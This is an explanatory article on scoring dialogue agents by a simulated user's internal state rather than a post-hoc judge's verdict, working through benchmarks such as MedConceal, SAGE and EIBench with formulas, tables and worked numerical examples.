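# Scoring dialogue agents by a simulated user's internal state instead of a judge's verdict

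## Simulated users and the ways to decide whether a conversation succeeded

A simulated user is a program that plays the human side of a conversation so that developers can test a dialogue agent without recruiting people. Most simulated users today are language models instructed to act as a patient, a customer or an unhappy friend. To decide whether the agent succeeded, developers can use a post-hoc judge, a person or another model that reads the finished transcript and gives a verdict. They can also have the simulator keep an internal state, a set of variables that the agent cannot see, such as the user's worries or trust. The agent then succeeds if the conversation brings that state to a chosen value, such as "concern addressed".

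Tests with real people are slow, expensive and impossible to repeat exactly. *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access* (Bernard and Balog, 2024) gives these as reasons to simulate the users of agents that help people find information. A simulator produces many dialogues cheaply, and the experimenter can control it and repeat the experiment. Toolkits such as *VISTA* (2026) exist for much the same reasons. *The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI* (Balog and Zhai, 2025) adds that simulated conversations can serve as training data for agents. A fixed script of user messages would be cheaper still, but *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent's answers soon diverge from the conversation the script was written for, and the next line no longer fits.

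A simulated user usually has a goal, some hidden information, a rule for replying and a profile of the person it represents. In an example from *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of errands across simulated services such as email and calendars, a woman asks her agent to answer her husband's email and move tonight's family dinner. Her goal is a new dinner time. Her preferred time is hidden information, because no connected service records it and the agent has to ask. Under the rule for replying, the simulator answers direct questions from its list of hidden items and declines to answer anything else, though it may correct a wrong value while the agent can still change course. Chong and colleagues separate the profile from the task, so that they can pair the same request with an expert or a novice and measure how much the agent's score depends on who is asking.

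The simulated user's rule for replying matters a great deal. Language models tend to know more than the average person and to answer too well, which Balog and Zhai call the "superuser" effect, and a user who volunteers everything leaves the agent nothing to find out. When the user is reticent, many agents don't ask. In 29.5% of attempts at MultiVerse's multi-turn tasks, the agent never consulted the user for information it needed. Simulators also break their own rules. Yang and colleagues cite an audit that found errors in 40 to 47% of conversations with one widely used customer-service simulator. Their reviewers found violations in only three of 100 conversations with their own simulator, but it only answers clarifying questions, which is a much narrower job than playing a frightened patient.

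### A knee injury on a remote island

*MedConceal* (Han, Chan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around the fact that patients often keep things from their doctors. It turns 300 cases from a Reddit forum where physicians answer health questions into structured profiles for simulated patients. Each profile contains the patient's demographics, medical history, personality and life situation, instructions on how the patient talks and discloses, and a list of hidden concerns with supporting snippets from the original thread. A hidden concern is a fear, misconception or practical barrier that the simulated patient holds but does not volunteer. The clinician, who may be a person or an AI system, sees only a short chart. In the part of the benchmark relevant here, the chart comes with the patient's initial preference and a target plan, and the clinician must address the main concern and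 guide the patient towards the plan.

In one case, the patient had a knee injury and lived on a remote island. Travel and cost made it hard to get care, but the patient did not mention them. A human clinician learned of both by asking and proposed a remote consultation. Doctor-R1, a medical model trained to ask clinical questions, had the same chart and up to 20 turns. It recommended an orthopaedic evaluation from the outset, and the difficulty of getting to one never came up.

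The case is typical of a larger group. Over all 300 cases, the human clinicians and Doctor-R1 had the same success rate, 42.7%, but often succeeded with different patients. Both succeeded in 63 cases, only the human in 65, only Doctor-R1 in another 65, and neither in 107. In the 65 cases where only the human succeeded, Doctor-R1 spent 89.4% of its turns on reassurance or instructions about the plan and 0.8% on probing for concerns, and it took an average of 19.3 turns, compared with the human's 7.9. Where only Doctor-R1 succeeded, it probed more than the human did (12.6% of turns compared with 6.0%). Probing for concerns therefore seems to matter more than whether the clinician is human. These percentages should be read with some caution, because Han and colleagues took the labels for each turn from the same evaluating model that drives the simulated patient's state, so a link between probing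 and success is to some extent built in.

### Three checks on the same two conversations

One way to score an agent is by what changed in the world, regardless of what anyone thinks of the conversation. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) made this approach popular. In its 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, a language model plays a customer, and the agent can look up and change records through software tools. At the end, a program compares the database with an annotated goal state. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a critical study of such simulated customers, the agent succeeds only if the database exactly matches this single correct outcome and the agent's messages contain the information the customer asked for, which the program checks by matching strings of text.

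The comparison involves no opinion, so anyone who repeats it on the same records gets the same answer. But it doesn't check how the agent reached the result, and Yao and colleagues accept that passing may be necessary but not sufficient. MultiVerse checks conduct separately, which gives an idea of how much the comparison can miss. In its tasks with standing instructions about how to act, 30.6% of the failed attempts met the outcome requirements but broke an instruction.

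The knee conversation changes no database, so there is no final state to compare with a goal state. Suppose a designer added a clinic's booking system. Doctor-R1's orthopaedic referral would appear there as a valid entry, with no sign that the patient could not make the journey. The designer could write "telehealth appointment" into the goal state, and Doctor-R1 would then fail, but an agent that booked telehealth for everybody would pass without asking a single question. The outcome that matters is whether the patient gets treatment, but that would happen weeks after the conversation, if at all, and the simulation does not cover that period.

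MedConceal defines success by the simulated patient's internal state. The simulator tracks whether the patient's main concern is hidden, revealed or addressed, and a case counts as a success if the status ever reaches "addressed", which it can do only after "revealed". Han and colleagues describe the result as "an observable projection of the simulator state, not a post-hoc annotator judgment", meaning that a function computes it from the record of states. The travel-and-cost concern reached "addressed" in the human clinician's conversation but stayed hidden in Doctor-R1's.

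This check separates the two conversations for the right reason. The designer wrote the barrier down in advance, so nobody has to guess from the transcript what the patient was holding back. However, the check covers only the variables the designer included in the state. If a real patient on that island also dreaded surgery, and the profile did not mention it, a conversation could end with the concern "addressed" and the patient no closer to treatment. The status also does not show whether a remote consultation is good enough for this knee. Han and colleagues state that their benchmark is not a complete test of medical correctness, and they do not report separately whether the patient accepted the plan.

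A post-hoc judge scores a conversation from its finished log. In Chong and colleagues' method, the designer writes grading notes in ordinary language, such as "Agent should enable Wifi", and a language model reads the whole log and marks each note as achieved or not. The agent's progress on a task is the share of notes achieved. Because the model can be wrong or inconsistent, they run it several times and take the majority answer. The judge does not need access to the database or any other part of the test environment, so the same procedure works for very different kinds of agent.

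Suppose a judge sees only the transcript of Doctor-R1's conversation, in which a patient has hurt a knee and the clinician advises an orthopaedic evaluation. The transcript doesn't mention how far the patient's island is from a hospital or how much the trip costs. The judge might notice that the clinician asked very little, but it could not tell which question would have mattered. If the designer added the grading note "the clinician finds out that travel and cost are obstacles", the judge could fail the conversation at once. The judge misses the failure because of what the designer gives it, and scoring a conversation after it ends doesn't by itself cause the problem.

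Judges can also assess qualities that neither a database nor a concern status records, such as whether telehealth was a sensible proposal, whether the clinician explained it clearly, and whether the tone was kind. How well they assess these is a separate question. On a scale from 0 to 2, MedConceal's transcript judge gave Doctor-R1's long conversations 1.967 for empathy and the human clinicians' 1.441, although the two had tied on success. Han and colleagues meant these scores to describe style, so they don't refute the use of judges, but they do show that a conversation can be more pleasant without being more successful at addressing the patient's concern.

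Designers mix these methods. MultiVerse uses both model judges and code that inspects the final records, and an attempt has to pass every check that applies to it. In MedConceal's other task, clinicians submit a list of the concerns they discovered, and a judge matches it against the profile.

### From agendas to emotions

The idea of following a simulated user's state is older than language models. Schatzmann and Young (2009), in *The Hidden Agenda User Simulation Model*, worked on a spoken system that helped visitors to a fictitious town find bars, restaurants and hotels. They split the user's state *S* into an agenda *A* and a goal *G*, and the goal into constraints *C* and requests *R*:

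*S* = (*A*, *G*), *G* = (*C*, *R*)

The constraints describe the venue the user wants, and the requests list what the user wants to know about it. The agenda is a stack of things the user still has to say, with the most urgent on top.

Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues gave a short example two years earlier in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*. The user wants a bar in the centre that serves beer, and needs its name, address and phone number. When the system misunderstands and starts looking for a wine bar, the simulator puts a correction on top of its agenda stack. After the system names Murphy's on Main Square, the agenda holds only the request for the phone number and a goodbye. Once the system supplies the number, only the goodbye is left.

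Schatzmann and Young scored success directly from the user's goal. They gave the system 100 points if it recommended a venue that met all the constraints and answered all the requests, nothing otherwise, and took off one point per turn. This required very little interpretation, because the two programs exchanged formal acts such as "inform (drinks = beer)" and a venue either served beer or did not. A system that Schatzmann and colleagues had trained on simulated users found the right venue in 145 of 160 dialogues with human volunteers. They could score these dialogues in the same way because they had given each volunteer a goal, which is easier to assign than a fear.

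Language models made simulated users far more fluent, but most of the early ones dropped the explicit state. *ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes most language-model simulators as stateless, meaning that the model reads its goal and the conversation so far and writes the next message in one step. Such a simulator can leave out much of its goal, and it stores no state that could be used for scoring. *ARGUS* therefore brings back the agenda stack. A language model updates the stack in one step, using a few permitted operations, and writes the reply in another.

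Other simulators track the user's psychological state. *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (2025) scores the agent by the rise and fall of a simulated user's numerical emotion score. The simulator in *EIBench* (2026) keeps levels of anger and trust, which set the tone of the user's next reply, while the one in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) writes a private thought and a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5 before each reply. *EmoHarbor* (2026) combines an internal state with a judge. A model reads the full history of the user's appraisals, emotions and goals, then grades the conversation from the user's point of view.

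A simple rule can cross a phone number off a list, but deciding whether an anxious patient now feels reassured takes interpretation, which these simulators leave to a language model. In MedConceal, for example, a model scores every clinician turn, and those scores move the patient's concern from one status to the next. A test that defines success by the simulated user's state may therefore involve as much model judgment as one that uses a judge after the conversation. Because the model makes these judgments during the conversation, they can also change what the simulated patient says next.

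Bernard and Balog offer a standard for comparing a simulated user's internal state with a judge's verdict as definitions of success. A simulator used for evaluation should predict how well the agent would perform with real users, and they found that the simulator whose behaviour most resembles people's is not always the one that predicts best. Neither a detailed internal state nor a sensible-sounding verdict is enough to meet that standard.

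## What counts as a simulator's internal state, and how a score is read from it

To score an agent by a simulated user's internal state, a designer has to decide what to record about the user, how each agent turn changes the record, and how to turn the finished record into a result. Let *s*ₜ be the state at turn *t*, *a*ₜ the agent's latest turn and *h*ₜ the conversation before it. An update rule *f* produces the next state:

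*s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *h*ₜ)

After *n* turns the simulator has a state trace, the sequence from *s*₀ to *s*ₙ. A projection *g* turns the trace into something reportable:

result = *g*(*s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ)

If *g* returns "yes" or "no", the result is state-defined success. *g* can also return a number, such as the user's final level of trust.

Zheng and colleagues use almost the same update rule to describe stateful simulators in general. They add that the simulator writes the user's next message after the update, using the new state. A stateless simulator skips the update, so it produces no trace to which *g* can be applied.

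The knee patient's island home and trouble with travel costs are not state in this sense, because they belong to the simulator's profile of the user, which the designer fixed before the conversation. Whether that trouble is still hidden is state, because the agent's questions can change it. A score computed from the profile alone would be the same for every agent.

When a language model carries out *f*, the same agent turn may move the state by different amounts in two runs. The projection is ordinary arithmetic or a comparison with a threshold, so it always gives the same result for the same trace.

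### Hidden from the agent, recorded for the experimenter

A result that depends on the simulator's hidden state is still observable, because the state is hidden only from the agent, and the experimenter can open the log afterwards. *EmoHarbor* makes this division explicit by keeping two memories. The agent can read one, which contains only the spoken turns. The other adds the simulated user's appraisal of the situation, emotions and goals after each agent turn, and only the simulator's own components can read it.

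The complete log lets an experimenter compute several results from one conversation. Besides success, Han and colleagues report how many turns passed before the main concern counted as addressed, and how many of those turns came after the patient revealed it. Together, these counts distinguish a clinician who is slow to discover a concern from one who discovers it quickly but then responds badly.

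"Observable" here means only that the experimenter can observe what the program recorded, not a feeling. If the simulator recorded a trust level of 70 where a real person would have felt no trust, the projection would still return 70.

### Three designs

*Sentient Agent as a Judge* describes a framework called SAGE, which keeps a single emotion score *e* between 0 and 100. Its update rule and projection are

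*e*ₜ = *f*(*S*, *c*ₜ₋₁, *e*ₜ₋₁), result = *e*ₙ

where *c*ₜ₋₁ is the conversation so far and *S* is the simulated user's description: a personality, a background story, a goal and a hidden intention. The hidden intention might be to receive sincere praise for something specific, or to hear that one is not at fault. At each turn a language model writes down what the agent is trying to convey, whether it suits the user's purpose, and what the user thinks and feels about it. It then chooses a change between −10 and +10. The new score sets the tone of the user's next message. At 100 the user says thank you and goodbye, and below 10 the user leaves.

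One example shows how much a single reply can change the score. Three agents replied to the same message from a user with an emotion score of 40, who said that they had been going to many events but something always felt missing. GPT-4o-Latest briefly suggested that the user might be looking for a deeper connection and asked what was missing, and the score rose to 50. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the feeling to a missing link in its own knowledge base, and the score fell to 30. The user replied that the analogy sounded impressive but they needed more. o3 gave a long answer with a list of four possible "gaps" and some exercises, and the score rose to 45.

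A final level is easy to understand but can mislead when conversations start at different levels. In the training scenarios of *EIBench*, the user's relationship with the agent starts at an average of 46 out of 100 when the user seeks comfort after a misfortune, and at 10 when the agent has to make up for its own mistake. A final level of 45 would be a slight decline in the first kind of scenario and a large improvement in the second.

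*EIBench* therefore measures progress. It keeps two numbers between 0 and 100, negative emotion and relationship, and after each agent turn the simulator adds a change to each. A program keeps the totals within range. Every scenario has three anchors for each number: a start, a realistic success and a clear failure. For a final value *x*, progress *p* is

*p* = (*x* − start) / (success − start), if *x* has moved towards success

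*p* = −(*x* − start) / (failure − start), if *x* has moved towards failure

with *p* limited to the range from −1 to 1. The score is a weighted average:

score = *λ* × *p*(relationship) + (1 − *λ*) × *p*(negative emotion)

In the published runs *λ* is 0.5, so both count equally.

Suppose, with invented anchors, that negative emotion starts at 80, has a target of 30 and ends at 55. It has fallen by 25 of the 50 points it needed to fall:

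*p* = (55 − 80) / (30 − 80) = 0.5

The relationship starts at 10, has a target of 50 and ends at 20. It has gained 10 of the 40 points it needed:

*p* = (20 − 10) / (50 − 10) = 0.25

With equal weights the score is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.375. The benchmark's leaderboard multiplies scores by 100, so this conversation would appear there as +37.5.

A change of the same size can count for more in one direction than in the other. If negative emotion starts at 80 and its failure anchor is 95, a rise to 90 gives −0.67, while a fall to 70 gives only 0.2, because the start is much closer to failure than to success. In one benchmark case, a customer demanded a refund 35 days after a purchase, the shop's limit was 14 days, and the agent, a small model called Qwen3-8B, kept restating the policy. Negative emotion ended at 91 and the relationship at 8, for a score of −0.81.

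The average can also hide what went wrong. Suppose negative emotion falls to its target of 30, but the relationship slips from 10 to 7, with a failure anchor of 0. The score is 0.35, nearly the same as in the worked example, although this user is calm and now trusts the agent less. Looking at the two numbers separately shows the difference.

The anchors depend a good deal on judgment. A language model proposes them from a rubric that ties ranges of the scale to visible behaviour. Negative emotion between 61 and 80, for instance, means terse or cutting replies and perhaps a threat to complain. The success anchor is supposed to be a plausible good ending, so a customer who has been refused a refund need not end up happy. With a target of 40 instead of 30, the emotion part of the worked example would rise from 0.5 to 0.625 even if the conversation were unchanged.

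*Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead builds its simulated users around specific concerns. Its Cognitive User Simulator plays merchants and couriers who receive calls from a food-delivery platform. The agent tries to recruit merchants into a paid promotion, or couriers into a rush-hour bonus programme. Each simulated user has several hidden concerns, drawn from a collection that the researchers prepared with specialists in the business. Each entry states the concern, the conditions under which the agent can resolve it, and the kinds of behaviour that make things worse, such as promising too much.

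The state consists of a willingness level *w* and a status for each concern, which can move from unresolved to partially addressed to resolved but never back. After each agent turn, willingness changes by an amount Δ*w*:

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ + Δ*w*ₜ

A positive Δ*w* requires progress on a concern, and harmful behaviour by the agent brings a penalty. The user may hang up at any point. Zhang and colleagues describe the condition for acceptance in words. In symbols, it amounts to

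accept only if *w*ₙ ≥ *W* and *k*ₙ ≥ *K*

where *k*ₙ is the share of concerns that the agent has covered, and *W* and *K* are minimum levels.

In SAGE, a warm reply can raise the emotion score whenever the model predicts that the user would enjoy it. In the Cognitive User Simulator, however, a merchant who worries about cost cannot accept an offer merely because the caller was pleasant. This restriction makes sense for a sales call, where the user has a decision to make. It would work much less well for simulating a friend who only wants someone to listen, because that friend may have no obstacle to resolve.

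### Who writes the state

The three designs also differ in how much freedom the language model has when it changes the state. SAGE gives it the most. Each scenario describes which kinds of reply should raise or lower the user's emotion, and the prompt instructs the model to take this into account, but the model can choose any size of change within the permitted range.

Some simulators let the model rewrite the whole state. In a prompt from *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), the model receives the conversation and the current state and returns an updated state as JSON. The same prompt works for any set of variables. But Zheng and colleagues warn that a model rewriting its state as text may break the format, gradually change the meaning or confuse the order of events. ARGUS therefore permits only a few fixed operations.

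*EIBench* sets rules for the size of a change. A generic acknowledgement is worth 1 or 2 points, a concrete answer to the user's concern 3 to 5, and a reply that shifts the user's position 6 to 8. Changes of up to 10 are reserved for rare events such as an explicit insult. These rules noticeably affect scores. In the worked example, negative emotion had to fall by 50 points, which is an average of 6.25 per turn over eight turns, the maximum in the published training runs. An agent that addressed the user's concern in every reply and earned 5 points each time would lower the total by 40 and score 0.8 for emotion. But the rules are instructions in a prompt, and the model still decides how large a change each reply deserves.

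The Cognitive User Simulator ties changes in willingness to changes in the concerns, which makes some errors easier to spot. For example, a trace breaks this rule if willingness jumps while every concern stays the same. The simulator still has to decide, during the conversation, whether the agent has met the condition for resolving a concern.

Han and colleagues use a fitted formula to update the simulated patient's state, rather than letting the language model set it directly. The model scores each clinician turn on ten features, such as emotional responsiveness and how specific the plan is. A logistic formula then combines these scores with a measure of how many words the turn shares with a patient's concern, and gives the probability that the patient reveals that concern. The formula's weights are fitted to data. The simulator averages the probabilities over time and changes the concern's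 status when the average is high enough.

A formula makes the last step reproducible, because anyone with the ten scores for every turn can recompute the statuses. When the model chooses a number freely, a reader can only judge whether its written reasons are convincing. Neither method guarantees that the initial judgment was right, and a formula applied to poor feature scores will still give a poor result.

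### Final value, best value or ever crossing a line

Two researchers can agree on the state and on every update but still disagree about whether the agent succeeded. Suppose a simulator tracked the knee patient's willingness to book a remote consultation, and the designer set the threshold for success at 70 (all numbers here are invented). Clinician A asks about obstacles, acknowledges the cost of travel and proposes the consultation, which raises willingness to 72. Clinician A then mentions that the patient will probably need to travel for a scan afterwards, and willingness drops to 50. Clinician B raises willingness more slowly, but it never drops.

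| | Start | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Best value | Ever reached 70? | Average, turns 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician A | 30 | 45 | 60 | 72 | 50 | 72 | Yes | 56.75 |
| Clinician B | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 65 | 65 | No | 53.75 |

Clinician A succeeds if the patient only has to reach 70 at some point, but fails if the patient has to be there at the end. A also beats B on best value but loses on final value. The final value seems the better choice here because the patient was willing only until the scan came up, and might not attend an appointment booked on the basis of turn 3.

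"Ever reached" makes more sense for things that cannot be undone, such as a patient telling the clinician about the cost of travel. MedConceal's success rule works this way, but its concerns never move back to an earlier status, so checking the final status would give the same result. The choice matters for quantities that can fall, such as willingness, trust or emotion.

An extra turn can raise or lower the final value, but it can never lower the best value. An agent scored on its best value therefore has more chances to reach the threshold if it talks for longer, including because the simulator mistakenly scores a turn too high. Han and colleagues report their 8-turn and 20-turn results separately, which is a wise precaution when the measure is whether the threshold was ever reached.

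*Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026), an audit of the programs that decide whether simulated robots have completed their tasks, describes a similar problem in robotics. Some benchmarks stop at the first state the program accepts, so a robot may get credit when it "only passes through the accepted state" on its way to somewhere else. If the knee patient's simulation had stopped at 72, it would have missed the drop to 50. SAGE likewise stops when the emotion score reaches 100. The "ever reached" and "final" results always agree at that threshold because the conversation ends there, so the simulation offers no evidence that the feeling would have lasted.

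SAGE's published results show that changing how a score is read from the simulator's state can reorder real systems. By average final emotion over 100 conversations, DeepSeek-R1 came 11th of 18 models, with 53.7, while GPT-4.5-Preview came sixth, with 62.7. *Sentient Agent as a Judge* also reports how many conversations ended at the top of the scale. DeepSeek-R1 had 31 and GPT-4.5-Preview had 23, so ranking by this count would put DeepSeek-R1 sixth, ahead of GPT-4.5-Preview. DeepSeek-R1 also had more conversations that ended at the bottom, 28 compared with 15. A model that delights some users and drives others away can have about the same average as one that leaves everyone moderately content.

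Zhang and colleagues compute two scores from the simulated users' internal state, the share of users who accept and the share of concerns the agent resolves. With simulated merchants, Kimi-K2.5 resolved 49.0% of concerns, and 39.8% of users accepted. GLM-5.1 resolved fewer concerns (46.2%), but more users accepted (42.3%). Each evaluation used 200 user profiles and three runs, so differences this small could be due to chance. The two scores can still disagree, because an agent can resolve one or two concerns for each of many users without resolving enough for any of them to accept.

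A projection can also use the whole conversation. *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories* (Tan, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tests emotional support in long conversations during which new troubles arise, such as a family gathering where relatives compare the user with more successful peers. A final value taken just after such an event would reflect the event as much as the agent, so one of the paper's measures is the average emotional level over all turns.

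An average ignores order, however. A user whose emotion goes from 20 to 40, 60 and 80 has the same average as one who goes from 80 down to 20. Tan and colleagues deal with this by also counting transitions. They divide the emotional scale into levels *e*₁ to *e*ₙ and estimate *m*ᵢⱼ, the probability that a user at level *i* moves to level *j* after one agent turn. Their volatility measure compares upward moves with the matching downward ones:

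volatility = Σ *ω*(*e*ᵢ) × (*e*ⱼ − *e*ᵢ) × (*m*ᵢⱼ − *m*ⱼᵢ), summed over all pairs with *i* < *j*

The weight *ω* gives more credit for lifting a user from a very low level, and the middle term gives more credit for larger moves. The result is positive for the rising user and negative for the falling one. The name is a little misleading because a high value means mostly upward movement, and a user who swings up and down equally often can score near zero.

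Their third measure is a pair of averages, the user's level before a transition and the level after it. If the probabilities are simple counts from one conversation, the gap between the averages is the total change divided by the number of turns. For clinician A, the averages are 51.75 and 56.75, and the gap of 5 is the overall gain of 20 divided by four turns. The gap therefore gives no information beyond the start and end values, though the averages show roughly where on the scale the user was during the conversation. Tan and colleagues estimate emotion from the dialogue instead of reading it from a simulator's log, but the same formulas work on any numeric trace.

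### Ratings at the end and neural activations

A simulator can keep a detailed state without using it to define success. In *EmoHarbor*, a separate model from the one that plays the user grades the finished conversation from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, including empathy, problem resolution and redundancy. The state history informs these scores but does not determine them, so two evaluating models could score the same trace differently. That could not happen if the score depended only on whether willingness ever reached 70.

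A score is read from the simulator's internal state if a program can compute it from the log without calling a language model. Otherwise, it is a judge's verdict. SAGE, *EIBench* and the Cognitive User Simulator pass this test with a short program. *EmoHarbor* still needs someone to make the final judgment, so it is a post-hoc judge with unusually good access to the simulated user. Asking the simulated user "How satisfied were you?" after the last turn is also post-hoc judging, even if the model that answers is the one that played the user. If the simulator instead writes a rating at every turn, a program can compute the score by averaging the ratings.

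A simulated user's internal state is something the simulator writes down, as a number, a label or a sentence. This is true even when the state is called "latent", as in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, where the latent state is written text. The word "internal" can also suggest a neural network's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as a language model processes text. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) uses linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on such activations, to detect persuasion in multi-turn conversations. A probe can detect information that the network represents, even if the model never writes it down.

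Reading a trust level of 70 from a log therefore doesn't require access to the model's activations, so the method works with commercial models that outsiders cannot inspect. For the same reason, the number need not correspond to anything in the model's computation, except that the model, or a formula based on its answers, produced it.

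## Requiring a concern to be revealed before it can be addressed

In MedConceal, a clinician who offers the knee patient a remote consultation gets no credit for solving the travel problem until the patient has mentioned it. Han and colleagues combine this reveal-before-address gate with a disclosure rule, which determines when the simulated patient will talk about the concern.

### From hidden to revealed

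Every concern starts hidden. A model called the turn evaluator scores each of the clinician's turns from 0 to 1 on ten features. Han and colleagues adapted seven of these from established schemes for analysing medical conversations: gathering information, responding to emotion, involving the patient in decisions, inviting worries, leaving room to talk, explaining why the treatment is needed, and dealing with obstacles or misconceptions. They added three of their own: how specific the plan is, whether the clinician answered the patient's latest question, and whether the turn sounds like a run through the benchmark's own categories. The simulator ignores this last feature when it updates the evidence for a reveal.

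If *z*₁ to *z*₁₀ are the feature scores and *o* is the turn's word overlap with a hidden concern, the probability *p* that the patient reveals that concern is

*p* = σ(*w*₁*z*₁ + … + *w*₁₀*z*₁₀ + *w*₁₁*o*)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any sum into a number between 0 and 1. The fitted weights *w* differ somewhat between the benchmark's four categories of concern: misconceptions, fears, communication barriers, and problems with money or access.

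The ten scores describe the turn as a whole, so they are the same for everything the patient is hiding. If a patient hides two worries from the same category, only word overlap distinguishes them. A question containing the word "travel" does more to reveal a worry about travel than one about insurance. "How would you get here?" means much the same thing but may share no words with the concern, in which case only its feature scores help reveal it.

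Although *p* is called a probability, the simulator does not draw a random number from it. It keeps a level of evidence *E* for each concern and updates it with a moving average:

*E*(new) = *α* × *E*(old) + (1 − *α*) × *p*

With the reported *α* of 0.65, the evidence *E* keeps 65% of its old value each turn, and the latest turn adds 35% of its *p*. The patient reveals the concern as soon as *E* reaches a high threshold, or once it has met a lower one for several turns in a row. For simplicity, the calculations below assume that *E* starts at zero and that the reported threshold of 0.20 is the only one.

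A single turn then reveals a concern only if 0.35 × *p* is at least 0.20, so *p* must be at least 0.57. If every turn has the same *p*, the evidence after *n* turns is

*E*ₙ = *p* × (1 − 0.65ⁿ)

If *p* stays at 0.21, the evidence is 0.1997 after seven turns and 0.2033 after eight, so the patient reveals the concern on the eighth turn.

| *p* on every turn | Reveal at threshold 0.20 | Reveal at threshold 0.25 |
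|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Turn 1 | Turn 2 |
| 0.40 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
| 0.30 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 |
| 0.21 | Turn 8 | Never |

The last row shows that the threshold can determine whether the concern is revealed at all, as well as how quickly. With a steady *p*, the evidence approaches *p* but never passes it. A clinician whose turns are all worth 0.21 will eventually learn about the concern if the threshold is 0.20, but never if it is 0.25, which Han and colleagues also tried.

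In real conversations, *p* varies from turn to turn. Suppose a clinician asks a good question with a *p* of 0.50. The evidence rises to 0.175, just short of the threshold. If the next turn has a *p* of only 0.25, the evidence becomes 0.65 × 0.175 + 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.201, and the patient speaks up after the weaker turn. This delay is reasonably lifelike, since people often need a moment before answering a difficult question. It also means that the turn just before a disclosure doesn't necessarily deserve the credit for it.

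The published formula has no constant term, so a turn that scored zero on everything would get a *p* of 0.5, and two such turns would be enough for a reveal. But most simulated patients kept their main concern hidden for 20 turns, so something else in the working version must prevent early reveals, perhaps negative weights or a constant that the published formula omits.

### From revealed to addressed

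Once the patient has revealed the main concern, a similar formula gives the probability that a turn addresses it, and the simulator averages these probabilities into a second level of evidence. The concern becomes addressed only if

- at least *L* turns have passed since the reveal,
- the turn's own probability is at least *η*,
- the averaged evidence has reached a threshold, and
- all of this holds for *K* turns in a row.

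The reported smoothing for this step is 0.70 and the threshold is 0.30. If the evidence starts at zero when the patient reveals the concern, one turn can raise it to at most 0.30 × *p*, so even a nearly perfect reply falls slightly short. Two turns with the same *p* reach the threshold if *p* is at least 0.59, and three do if it is at least 0.46. The minimum lag and the required run of good turns can make the wait longer. These rules achieve Han and colleagues' aim of preventing a clinician from succeeding with a single persuasive sentence.

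The formula for addressing a concern uses the same ten features but leaves out the word overlap. Whether a reply counts as dealing with this particular patient's problem therefore depends mainly on how the turn evaluator scores features such as "dealing with obstacles".

### How much of the success rate is elicitation?

The table shows the results for MedConceal's 300 cases. The fifth column is the success rate divided by the reveal rate.

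| Clinician | Limit | Revealed | Addressed (success) | Addressed, out of revealed | Turns from reveal to addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human clinicians | 10 minutes | 48.7% | 42.7% | 88% | 3.34 |
| Doctor-R1 | 8 turns | 34.7% | 15.0% | 43% | 3.00 |
| Doctor-R1 | 20 turns | 43.7% | 42.7% | 98% | 3.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 turns | 31.3% | 29.3% | 94% | 3.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 turns | 33.7% | 33.3% | 99% | 3.04 |
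| GPT-5.2 | 8 turns | 8.7% | 7.7% | 88% | 3.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 turns | 14.0% | 12.6% | 90% | 3.05 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 8 turns | 6.3% | 3.0% | 47% | 3.00 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 20 turns | 7.3% | 7.3% | 100% | 3.05 |
| Llama3-OpenBioLLM-8B | 8 turns | 1.3% | 1.3% | 100% | 3.00 |
| Llama3-OpenBioLLM-8B | 20 turns | 4.0% | 4.0% | 100% | 3.00 |

With every AI system, concerns took about three turns to go from revealed to "addressed". Doctor-R1's 45 successes with the eight-turn limit averaged 3.000 turns. Five different models are unlikely to be equally quick at helping patients, so three turns is probably the minimum under the scoring rules. This is an inference, because Han and colleagues do not give the values of *L* and *K*.

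If the inference is right, a clinician with eight turns must get the patient to reveal the concern by about turn five. Doctor-R1 often seems to have done this too late. With eight turns, its patients revealed the main concern in 104 cases, but it succeeded in only 45. With 20 turns, it succeeded in 128 of 131. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much quicker. Subtracting the last column from the average time to success puts the reveal at around turn two in its successful eight-turn conversations, compared with around turn eight in Doctor-R1's successful 20-turn conversations.

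In the eight-turn test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly twice Doctor-R1's success rate, even though Doctor-R1 got slightly more patients to reveal their main concern. If Doctor-R1 had addressed revealed concerns as often as it did with 20 turns, its success rate would have been about 34%, higher than Claude's. So the eight-turn test measures both whether the clinician asks and how early.

With 20 turns, patients revealed the main concern in about 308 conversations across the five AI systems, and about 300 of these became successes. The step from revealed to addressed therefore hardly affects the success rate, which mostly measures elicitation, the skill of getting patients to say what they are holding back. This reading is also an inference. Han and colleagues present success as a measure of whether the clinician deals with the key barrier, and these models may be excellent at this once they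 know the barrier. However, the same ten features drive both steps, so a clinician who scores well enough for a reveal has a good chance of passing the next step too. A version of the test in which the concern starts out revealed would help to separate the two skills.

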